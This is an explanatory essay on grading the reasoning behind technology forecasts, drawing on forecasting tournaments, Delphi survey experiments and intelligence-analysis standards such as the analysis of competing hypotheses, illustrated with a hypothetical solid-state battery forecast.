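# Scoring the reasons behind technology forecasts, not only the dates

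## What it means to score an argument as well as a forecast

Technology forecasting means predicting when a new technology will arrive, or how far it will have spread by a certain year. Where past data give little guidance, forecasters ask experts for a timing judgment, which is an estimate of when something will happen or of the probability that it happens by a given date. Many experts also write down their reasons, but this text, called the rationale, is seldom scored separately. Researchers who run forecasting tournaments, in which people put probabilities on future events, have learned a good deal about training forecasters and combining their numbers. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* that these researchers have studied rationales much less systematically.

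A hypothetical case shows what scoring the rationale could add. In December 2026, a battery engineer gives a 70% probability that carmakers will sell 100,000 cars with solid-state batteries in at least one calendar year up to 2032. These batteries have a solid instead of a liquid between their electrodes. Her rationale has two premises, or claims on which the 70% depends: that some factory will scrap fewer than one in twenty of the solid-state cells it makes by the end of 2029, and that a solid-state cell will cost at most a fifth more than an ordinary lithium-ion cell by the end of 2030. After 2032, there are four ways her forecast could have turned out.

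| | The premises came true | The premises failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales reached 100,000 by 2032 | Right date, right reasons: scrap and prices fell, and carmakers bought the cells | Right date, wrong reasons: the cells stayed expensive, but a government paid carmakers to fit them |
| Sales did not reach 100,000 by 2032 | Wrong date, right reasons: the cells were cheap by 2030, then a run of fires led regulators to halt sales until 2034 | Wrong date, wrong reasons: factories went on scrapping a third of their cells |

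A score for the 70% only separates the top row from the bottom row. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes the same point about forecasts of catastrophe: a forecaster can be accurate with a bad theory, or miss despite having the fundamental drivers right. If subsidies drove the sales, the engineer's views on the next battery deserve less trust than her record suggests, and if fires made her forecast miss despite a sound argument, they deserve more.

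The lower left cell deserves some suspicion, because people with failed forecasts also like to place themselves there. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists "off on timing" among the defences that the psychologist Philip Tetlock catalogued in his 2005 book on expert political judgment, along with "close call" and "bad luck". An engineer who wrote her premises down in 2026 can show that they came true, while one who kept no record can only claim it.

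### How the number gets its score

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The engineer's 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the cars sell and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Since some questions are harder than others, Karvetski and colleagues also compare each forecast with the median of the eleven forecasts other people made just before it. If that median were 50% and the cars sold, the engineer would beat the crowd by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

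Calibration is a property of many forecasts together: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Philip Tetlock says in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that the things his experts were 90% confident about happened more like 70% of the time. The average Brier score on such forecasts, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as the experts would have got by answering 50% throughout. Answering 70% would have averaged 0.21. Good calibration is still not enough to make a forecast useful, because someone who gives every project the same average success rate may be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

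Timing judgments often come as a spread of dates, which needs a different measure. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all desk work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

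Dates of this kind are quantiles, and pinball loss is a way to score them. Take a quantile level α (0.25, say), the date q that the expert gave for it, and the date x on which the event really came. In the version that Karvetski and colleagues use, the loss is

α(x − q) if the event came after q, and (1 − α)(q − x) if it came before,

averaged over the quantiles. Suppose the panel's majority agrees in 2045. The 2039 date costs 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, the 2050 date 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the 2065 date 0.25 × 20 = 5, for an average loss of 3 years. Agreement in 2030 would bring the loss to 8.5. The lopsided weights keep experts honest. At the 75% date, each year by which the event comes late costs three times as much as a year by which it comes early, so an expert does best by naming the date she really thinks has a 75% chance of being late enough.

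### Why dates alone teach slowly

If the median expert is right, the loss calculated above will stay hypothetical until about 2050. Scorers of other long-range forecasts have waited nearly as long. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored experts' judgments from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The longest of the 1997 forecasts ran to 2022, and the team did its analysis in 2022 and 2023. A tournament on long-term risks to humanity collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but the tournament's central, long-term questions will not resolve for decades.

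Even after the wait, a single outcome reveals little about a forecaster's skill, because it is mostly noise. Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated forecast of 10%. Sometimes the event happens anyway, and the forecaster is penalised with a Brier score of 0.81 despite having the odds exactly right. Separating skill from luck therefore takes many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers who have the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2% of forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in one of the big tournaments, also puts the number of questions needed at around 100. But solid-state batteries will reach the mass market only once, and the engineer forecasting the date cannot be asked a hundred similar questions that resolve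 by next autumn.

Some old forecasts can't be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, notes that historical long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for instance if the agency that measured the quantity stops doing so reliably.

Getting the answer early does not fix the problem either. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If that happens, a 60% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16, however early the solution comes. But an expert who expected slow, steady progress until the late 2030s and one who thought a proof could come any month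 may both have said 60%. They would get the same score, although an early solution fits only the second expert's view. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the panel's rationales, which run to 1.7 million words.

### Two different grades for a rationale

People use "scoring the argument" to mean two things. One is a quality rating, in which a rater scores the reasoning in a rationale without knowing the outcome. The other is a premise check, in which someone later checks whether a stated premise came true.

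A rater who reads the engineer's text in 2026 would ask whether she looked up how long earlier battery factories took to cut their scrap, and whether she allowed for lithium-ion cells improving in the meantime. The rater might also catch an outright mistake. Suppose the engineer writes that sales need both premises, that each has an 80% chance, and that neither affects the other. Then her 70% is too high, because the chance that both premises hold is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the rater can see this without waiting until 2032. The premise check happens in January 2030, three years before the sales question closes. Somebody looks up the scrap figures, without judging her reasoning.

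A rationale can be well reasoned and still turn out wrong, or the reverse. The engineer may reason impeccably and be wrong because the only promising factory burns down. A colleague may write that batteries always get cheaper, offer no figures, and be right about the price. Checking whether premises came true is also a noisy test of reasoning. Someone who gives each of ten premises an 80% chance should expect two of them to fail, so one failure is weak evidence that she reasoned badly. But these checks provide more observations than the forecast alone, and provide them sooner. A premise can also come true without causing the predicted outcome. For example, battery prices might fall on schedule, but people might buy the cars because of the subsidy.

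The order of the two grades matters, because a rater who knows the outcome will find it hard to judge the reasoning on its own. A commenter who works in pharmaceutical research, responding to the April 2024 forum post *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, proposes asking whether the evidence established each claim the argument depends on or merely suggested it. The assessor then seals that judgment before the outcome is known, so that hindsight cannot make a lucky forecast look well reasoned. Sealing does not ensure that the rating itself is good, however. Karger and colleagues concede that nobody has a gold-standard measure of how good an explanation is, so the usefulness of quality ratings depends on whether they correlate with something measurable, such as accuracy.

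### Three questions for the evidence

Recording and grading reasons costs expert time. Whether it makes forecasts better comes down to three questions, and the answers need not agree.

An expert may notice a gap in her reasoning when she writes it out, and reading a colleague's rationale may give her a fact she lacked or pass on a mistake. Delphi surveys, in which anonymous experts see a summary of one another's answers between rounds, are directly relevant to whether giving or exchanging reasons improves estimates. Karger and colleagues propose scoring a rationale by how much readers' Brier scores fall after they read it. If a reader moves from 40% to 60% and the event happens, her Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.16, and the rationale scores 0.20. If the event does not happen, the rationale scores −0.20. Karger and colleagues warn that the explanations people find most persuasive could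 make them less accurate.

Ratings of an argument's quality could predict the accuracy of single forecasts (forecast-level accuracy) or a person's average accuracy over many (forecaster-level accuracy). Karvetski and colleagues find a much stronger link with the average. A rating that predicts accuracy would be useful even if it never improved anyone's forecasting, because people could use it to decide whose forecasts to discount before any outcome is known.

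Another question is whether later grading improves an expert's next forecasts. When the engineer learns in 2030 that she was right about prices and wrong about scrap, she may revise how she thinks about factories, or she may explain the miss away. Only a comparison between experts who get such grades and experts who do not could settle this, even if results on the other two questions were strong.

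### The dispute over missing rationales

The 2024 forum post contains the fullest version of the complaint that forecasting throws away its best product. Its author, a co-founder of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than the final probability, and that tournaments give forecasters no incentive to produce either in depth. A contest may pose 30 to 50 questions, because scores on fewer would be too noisy to identify the best forecasters, but this leaves those forecasters little time to reason about each one. The author reports spending half a day on one supposedly easy Supreme Court case and improving the model hour after hour. FutureSearch was building forecasts with visible reasoning for clients, which gave the author a stake in the argument, but more questions do leave less time for each.

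A sceptical reply came from inside Open Philanthropy's forecasting grant programme, which Tereick (2024) had announced earlier that year with a staff of two. It argued that rationales take effort to produce and that bare numbers are often enough, since people use weather forecasts without knowing what goes into them because the forecasts have a track record. People can also see from bare numbers when opinion shifts and where forecasters disagree. The reply added that some of the demand for rationales may be distrust of numbers that deserve trust, in which case AI-written explanations could just lead people to suspect that the reasons are invented instead of the numbers. The post's author partly agreed, but answered that senior people tend to glance at the calibration chart, nod, and ask how they are supposed to use the forecast. This evidence is anecdotal, but it describes a different problem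 from distrust.

The weather comparison is the reply's best point, but it also shows where the reply stops applying. A weather service earns trust by issuing forecasts every day and checking them the next. An expert on solid-state batteries or AGI has no such record and will not have one soon, so a reader who distrusts the expert's number has little except the expert's reasons to judge it by.

A harsher critic, a former top-ranked player on the prediction market Manifold, doubts both the numbers and the reasons. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the critic puts effective-altruist spending on forecasting at about $100 million and sees no decisions that are demonstrably better for it. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its research had informed very important decisions, but that many of the details were confidential. Outsiders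 therefore cannot weigh most of the evidence.

Publishing the reasons behind a forecast has become easier, at least for AI systems. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities from experts, who contribute only numbers, alongside the written reasoning of three AI forecasting systems, including FutureSearch's.

Reasons are still useful even if readers trust every number. In the 2024 thread, a FutureSearch employee recalls the case of a president whose advisers each see about a 70% chance that a terrorist leader is at a certain place. If two advisers start from even odds and rely on independent evidence, their estimates combine to about 84%. If both read the same report, the combined estimate stays at 70%. The president has to ask for their reasons to find out whether their evidence is independent.

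## Reasons in Delphi surveys: collecting them and passing them round

The president could have his advisers meet and argue it out, but Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, names three faults of meetings: the person who talks most sways the group, much of the talk serves personal interests instead of the problem, and people conform. In a Delphi survey, experts exchange reasons through anonymous questionnaires instead of meeting. Norman Dalkey helped develop the method at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. RAND researchers had also tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which they could check within a day, unlike forecasts about war and technology.

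Delphi surveys have collected reasons from the start. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes an experiment from the early 1950s in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. After the first questionnaire, interviewers asked each expert to explain the reasoning behind the number and break it down by industry. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at first, and about three times the lowest after five questionnaires.

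### The original procedure

Brown illustrates the later, standard procedure with a question about the world's population in 2000. In round one, the experts give an estimate and rate their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. In round two, they see the group's median and interquartile range, the range holding the middle half of the estimates. They may revise their estimates, and they write down their reasons. Experts with low estimates mentioned birth control and growing prosperity, while those with high estimates mentioned medical advances and people's reluctance to use birth control. In round three, the organisers circulate a summary of the reasons on both sides, and the experts say which arguments fail to convince them and why. In round four, the organisers also circulate these counter-arguments. The median of the final estimates is the group's answer.

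All of Brown's experts give reasons, but in the version Dalkey calls typical, only those whose estimates fall in the top or bottom quarter have to. An expert with an outlying estimate may know something the others don't, or may have made a mistake, and a written reason helps the others tell which. But half the panel then gives no reasons, so nobody can grade the reasoning behind the majority view. The rule also gives busy experts a motive to move towards the middle to avoid writing. Dalkey noticed that surprisingly many people moved exactly to the nearest edge of the middle half. But most of his groups exchanged only numbers, so people seem to move there even when there is no writing to avoid.

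*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the first big use of the Delphi method for technology. Six panels answered four questionnaires each, about two months apart, and 82 people returned at least one. The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by listing inventions that the world needed and might get within 50 years. Its members then divided each invention's probability among future periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave it a 50% chance. In the third questionnaire, the organisers asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves. In the fourth, they printed the minority's reasons next to the majority's view. The answers to two of the questions developed as follows, shown as the median year with the interquartile range in brackets.

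| | Second questionnaire | Third questionnaire | Fourth questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widely accepted use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

On hereditary defects, the minority argued that doctors would have to treat the embryo, which they could not reach in the womb, so someone would first have to learn to grow a foetus outside it. This is a premise in the sense used here, and a later reader can check it. On the drugs, the minority expected a wait of 50 years or more, because research had barely begun and public hostility would slow it down. After reading this argument for a late date, the panel moved its median 17 years earlier. But the organisers had also reworded the question, and the panel's membership had changed between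 rounds, so the effect of the argument is unknown.

The reasons were more clearly useful on the population panel. Its members expected growth to level off without famine, and said this depended partly on food distribution. The automation panel did not expect an effective worldwide system for distributing food until later in the 21st century. Nobody could have spotted this tension from the population figures alone. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the population forecasts would have stayed so optimistic if the panel had spent another round or two on its reasons.

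### What numbers can do without reasons

Many later surveys left the reasons out. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) already describes the feedback between rounds as usually statistical summaries. Reasons take longer to prepare than a median because somebody has to read, shorten and sort them. Online tools have made this easier, and Belton, Wright and colleagues report in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that organisers now circulate written reasons much more often than in earlier decades.

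Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties, but they had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. These counts don't measure the size of the gain. They also don't show that exchanging reasons caused it, because laboratory Delphis differed from the original in important ways, including the kind of feedback they gave.

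Sharing only the numbers can improve a group's answer if the people who know least move most. Suppose two well-informed experts expect a technology in 2030 and two others expect it in 2050, so the median is 2040. After seeing the median, the first two keep their date and the others move to 2040, which makes the new median 2035. The group's answer is now better if the technology arrives in 2031 and worse if it arrives in 2050, though nobody has learned a new fact about the technology.

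Dalkey found this pattern among students who answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. People who kept their first answer had generally been more accurate than people who changed it. After seeing the median and the interquartile range, groups improved their median on 89 questions, worsened it on 51 and left it unchanged on 80. Rethinking answers without feedback did not help in one experiment, where nine medians got better and nine got worse.

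The method also works on real forecasts, but it can make a panel look surer than it should be. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, had 151 students predict economic, demographic and political figures up to about six months ahead, and could score 32 of the 40 questions. Group medians improved in 35% of cases and got worse in 11%. But the students' disagreement shrank much faster than their error, so the narrower range was a very misleading sign of greater accuracy. The ratio of error to spread went up on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8.

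### Do reasons add anything?

Dalkey tested whether exchanging reasons improved answers, using two groups of students who answered the same questions over three rounds. In the experimental group, anyone whose second answer fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to give reasons. The organisers circulated a summary of these reasons in round three, along with the usual numbers. The control group saw only numbers and wrote its reasons in round three, too late for anybody to read them. The experimental group did no better than the control group.

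Dalkey says "unequivocally" that the reasons did not increase accuracy. That claim is too strong for a comparison between two groups on one set of about 20 questions, in which none of the changes was statistically significant. The experiment does make a large benefit unlikely for questions of this kind. But students who have never thought about a subject, such as telephones in Africa, have few useful reasons to share. Dalkey suspected that adding more opinions brings quickly diminishing returns, and that hard information might do better.

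His next experiments supported that suspicion. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, compared two changes to the usual feedback. The first told people where their own answer ranked in the group, for example that it was higher than 80% of the others. Dalkey had hoped this would keep them from simply moving toward the median, but it worked no better than the median and quartiles. The second added a relevant fact to the usual numbers. This made the answers significantly more accurate, and people changed more of them.

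RAND measured a group's error as the absolute value of ln(median ÷ true answer), so an answer twice the true value counts the same as one half the true value. Dalkey and Brown report that the average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81 among groups that received a fact, which means their answers went from being wrong by a factor of about 3.6 to a factor of about 2.2. In the control groups, it fell from 1.20 to 1.14, or from a factor of about 3.3 to 3.1.

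So a rationale may help mainly by giving readers a fact they didn't know. The battery engineer's colleagues may learn more from the current scrap rate at a pilot factory than from her opinion that scrap will fall. The RAND comparison makes rationales look more useful than they are, though, because the researchers chose facts that were true and relevant, while a panellist's reasons mix facts with hunches and mistakes. To narrow that gap, Brown suggested that experts say what they need to know and that a "resource analyst" look it up and circulate the answers with their sources. Brown conceded that a long list of questions could make this cumbersome.

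Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, report results more favourable to sharing reasons. They had people forecast political and economic events and then reconsider after seeing group statistics, other people's reasons or nothing. Forecasts improved in all three conditions, even without feedback, in contrast to Dalkey's result. An improvement between rounds therefore does not prove that the feedback worked. But the improvements seem to have come about differently. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, and their changes tended to be for the better.

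Reasons can also stop a panel from agreeing too easily. *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) reports a real Delphi survey in which some experts saw only rationales and others saw rationales with summary statistics. The two groups changed their opinions to about the same degree, but on one section of the questionnaire, agreement fell among those who saw only rationales. That may be a good thing, since Dalkey and Brown's students converged considerably without becoming much more accurate. More experts dropped out of the group that also received statistics, even though experts later said they would rather have both. Meijering and Tobi did not measure accuracy, so their result does not show whether the extra disagreement was useful.

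### Why good reasons may fail to spread

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, argue that a panel's forecasts improve when people with worse forecasts move towards those with better ones more than the reverse, and that written rationales should encourage this. It should also help if the less confident people are the ones who change their forecasts. A 2011 study of people forecasting Australian rules football, by Fergus Bolger, Andrew Stranieri, George Wright and John Yearwood, found some support for the point about confidence. But the reasons people write in such panels are sometimes not very persuasive.

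In their 2023 experiment, Bolger and colleagues controlled which answers and reasons people read. They first asked 30 people to answer ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks, and to give their reasons. Then 252 other people answered the same questions. Each saw between 6 and 18 of the earlier answers with the reasons for them, always two against their own view for every one in favour, and could then revise their answer.

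People rarely changed their answers. Even in the most responsive condition, they changed just over one in ten. Overall, changes from wrong to right were about as common as changes from right to wrong, so the exchange did not improve accuracy. On one question, the arguments led many more people to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

The result is a little less discouraging than it looks. Every participant was shown a majority that disagreed with them, so the majority view was no guide to the right answer, whereas in a real panel it often would be. Most participants also started with the right answer, so more people could switch away from it than to it. If 65 people in 100 start out right and five switch in each direction, 14% of the 35 who were wrong have changed their answer, but only 8% of the 65 who were right. Equal numbers of good and bad switches therefore suggest that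 people with wrong answers changed them more readily.

Yes-or-no answers also hide smaller changes of opinion. Someone who goes from 90% to 60% confidence in "yes" has not switched answers, but if the answer turns out to be "no", her Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.36. Participants could revise their confidence, but Bolger and colleagues' measure of accuracy counted only switches. An expert who gives a date can move it by two years after reading a good argument. Bolger and colleagues note that answers in real Delphi surveys usually change a good deal between rounds, and most of these surveys use scales with more than two points.

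#### Following the majority

When a survey prints the median next to the reasons, a panellist can follow the crowd without reading the reasons. In Dalkey's data, how far people moved depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the true answer. Moving toward the median helps when the majority is right, but it wastes the knowledge of a minority with a better argument. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that people are most likely to change their minds for the right reasons if the group is mixed and minority opinion is protected. Anonymity provides some of that protection, and showing the reasons before the median might provide more.

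#### Trusting one's own answer

In the 2023 experiment, a two-to-one majority did not persuade most people to change their answers. Bolger and colleagues point to earlier research in which people gave too little weight to advice relative to their own opinion, and judged new information in ways that favoured the answer they already preferred. Their own participants began with an average confidence of just over 77%. Less confident participants were no more likely to switch, unlike in the football study, where less confident people were more likely to do so. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed more answers, but their accuracy improved no more than that of other participants.

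Knowing which colleagues to listen to might help readers, but self-ratings are an unreliable guide. When Dalkey asked students to rate their confidence or competence, the correlation between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups, and the students who rated themselves highest were no more accurate than the whole group. The group's average rating was more useful, since groups made smaller errors on questions where their members felt surer.

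#### Too much to read

A panel of 20 may produce 20 rationales for every question, and a long survey has dozens of questions. Belton and colleagues used the same set-up as the 2023 experiment to test when people become overloaded. Participants rated the workload at a median of 53 out of 100, close to what other studies have found for video games. Being in a group of 19 instead of 7 made no significant difference. At least 80% rated their enjoyment and interest above the midpoint of the scale.

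Some participants may still have skimmed the rationales. When the rationales contained a variety of arguments, people in groups of 13 spent an average of 58 minutes on the task, but those in groups of 19 spent only 47, even though they had 50% more rationales to read. Even the most varied sets contained only three different arguments for each side, reworded or repeated to fill the longer lists. Eighteen different arguments would be a harder test, and experts on a technology can write much longer arguments than participants in an online experiment.

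Panellists who read every reason can still be misled by a persuasive but mistaken one. Bolger and colleagues suspect that this is a particular problem with forecasts, because an event may or may not happen whatever the best arguments beforehand suggested. The better argument may be a more reliable guide when people estimate something that is already a fact.

### Surveys that collect arguments for their own sake

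Some variants of Delphi do not aim for a single number. The computer scientist Murray Turoff, who edited *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975) with Harold Linstone, devised the policy Delphi for questions about what to do. The organisers recruit people who disagree, so as to get the strongest case for each option. Panellists rate the options for desirability and feasibility, and the arguments for importance and soundness. The scales have no neutral point, so everyone has to take a side. The organisers then look for the cause of each disagreement. Two people who both find a plan undesirable may think so for opposite reasons, and a median rating would not show this.

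The Finnish futures researcher Osmo Kuusi adapted the idea to technology in the 1990s. The main product of his argument Delphi is a set of relevant arguments about a possible development, which panellists put forward and test against one another. Such a panel might never agree on a date for solid-state batteries, but it could still establish that the optimists expect scrap rates to fall as they did in earlier battery factories, while the pessimists think the new material is too brittle for that. Later readers could then check whether scrap rates had fallen.

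These formats are hard to use with large panels. Belton and colleagues mention a 2015 Japanese technology survey with 4,309 participants, none of whom could have read everyone's reasons. An automated format called Dynamic Argumentative Delphi reduces the number of rationales each panellist must review, though Belton and colleagues warn that there may still be too many to read carefully. A panel could also include a chatbot under Bolger and colleagues' general description of such groups, but they tested only people.

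Votes on arguments can't replace a rating of their quality. When a panel rates a claim as important and sound, it shows only that the panel finds the claim convincing, and the 2023 participants also found some of the wrong arguments convincing. In the IDEA protocol, experts discuss their reasons between two private estimates, but the process still ends by averaging the estimates. Grading the reasoning itself requires criteria that don't depend on how many people agree with it.

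## Rating reasoning before the outcome is known: methods from intelligence analysis and expert panels

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge arguments before knowing the outcome. An analyst who predicts when a country will have a new missile may wait a decade for the answer, and the country may keep the missile secret. After US agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring common standards for their analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets out these standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

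The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. They should also show why the analysis matters to its readers, argue clearly and logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use visuals where they help. Each agency must regularly review its reports against the standards, and ODNI reviews reports from all the agencies.

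Under the rules on wording, an analyst who writes "likely" must mean a probability of 55–80%, so the battery engineer's 70% would count as likely. She must also distinguish this probability from her confidence, which depends on the quality of her evidence. The original 2007 directive did not define levels of confidence, and according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, agencies have interpreted the term inconsistently.

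The standard on assumptions matters most for technology dates. Analysts should state any assumption the argument depends on, explain what would follow if it were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgment. The engineer would have to say how her 70% would change if factories kept scrapping a third of their cells, and which figures would show that this was happening.

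*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) describes the rating scale that ODNI's reviewers use. On most standards, reviewers rate a report as poor, fair, good or excellent. For accuracy, they only note whether the judgments are unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, so a definite forecast gets a good mark whether or not it later comes true.

### Laying out assumptions and hypotheses

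Analysts also use structured analytic techniques, which are fixed procedures for laying out hypotheses, evidence and assumptions. In a key assumptions check, they write down their argument, list all its assumptions, and ask what could make each one false. The engineer stated two premises in her rationale, about scrap and price. A colleague reviewing it with her might add that regulators have to allow the cars on the road, and that carmakers have to want solid-state cells even if they cost a fifth more than ordinary ones. If fires later halted sales, her record would show whether she had considered the risk.

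The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known techniques. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Analysts list the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then rate each piece of evidence against each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The matrix below applies this to the year when sales of cars with solid-state batteries first reach 100,000, using invented evidence from December 2026.

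| Evidence | 2029 or earlier | 2030–2032 | After 2032, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot factory scraps a third of its cells | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two carmakers have ordered cells for 2030 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Lithium-ion cells keep getting cheaper | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Three firms have opened solid-state laboratories | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Analysts delete evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, such as the new laboratories, and add up only the negative ratings. They treat the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. They then test whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings, report their conclusion, and list future events that would support or undermine it.

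In this example, the earliest date comes out worst and the other two tie. But the tally leaves out how often comparable products have met such dates. Suppose the orders are twice as likely if the cars reach the mark in 2030–2032 as if they reach it later, and the reverse is true of cheaper lithium-ion cells. The two pieces of evidence then cancel out. If comparable products have arrived after such a period twice as often as during it, the late date is twice as likely as the middle one.

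Changing one rating would also break the tie. An analyst who thinks the orders are highly inconsistent with a late date will enter −2 instead of −1, which puts the middle date ahead. ACH has no rule for choosing between the two ratings.

### Do the techniques improve judgment?

Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, noted that there had been little systematic evaluation of these techniques. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, list a few very small earlier studies of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In one, with 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis.

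Dhami and colleagues ran a randomised test with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on an invented problem, while the other half worked on the same problem in their own way. The analysts had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe, how common 12 traits were in each, and which of the traits he had. If the traits are independent of one another, the Conda tribe is the most likely answer, at 46%, according to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

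ACH made no clear difference to the answers. Nine of its 25 users (36%) chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 control analysts who reached a conclusion (33%). Blind guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

Many of the trained analysts did not follow the method. Five counted only the evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course. Following the method more strictly might not have helped, though, because the official tally leaves out the supporting evidence and the sizes of the tribes. Only three ACH users took the sizes into account, compared with 13 control analysts.

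The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe, which Dhami and Mandel had analysed with another colleague in 2018. ACH users missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average and the control group by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Randomly chosen probabilities would have missed by 33. ACH users were much better at telling which traits were informative, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

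Correcting the analysts' arithmetic reduced error far more than the training did. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% on average in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to total 100% cut the average error of all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted numbers across analysts cut it to 9. A rater can catch this kind of mistake without knowing anything about the tribes or the outcome.

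The participants averaged only 14 months' experience, and real intelligence problems seldom come with exact figures. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should do better on messier problems. It might, because it is meant to stop people from overlooking hypotheses. That was no help in the study, where the question listed all four hypotheses, but it could help with a technology forecast, which doesn't come with such a list.

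The evidence for other techniques is also thin. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, cites Stephen Coulthart's review of 12 core techniques. Coulthart found that researchers had studied six of them, three in credible studies, and that only one had consistently worked.

Marcoci and colleagues also summarise a 2018 critique by Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock of the theory behind the techniques. A technique that reduces one bias may create the opposite one, for example by turning overconfidence into underconfidence. Splitting a judgment into many small ones also gives analysts more chances to make mistakes, which can accumulate. The results of the tribe experiment fit this concern. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine control analysts whose consistency the researchers could assess.

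### What a written trail is worth

Defenders of the techniques value them for more than accuracy. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that they are valuable mainly because they make reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. They leave a record that colleagues can review and revise as events develop, and analysts can learn from the feedback.

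The tribe experiment gives this argument some support. Fifteen ACH users and one control analyst tested how far their conclusions depended on their assumptions. Eighteen ACH users also named at least one future observation that would bear on their conclusion, although only the ACH group had instructions to do so. A technology forecaster who named such observations would give later readers something to check. The researchers could also use the matrices to compare every ACH user's conclusion with the working behind it, but could make that comparison for only 16 control analysts.

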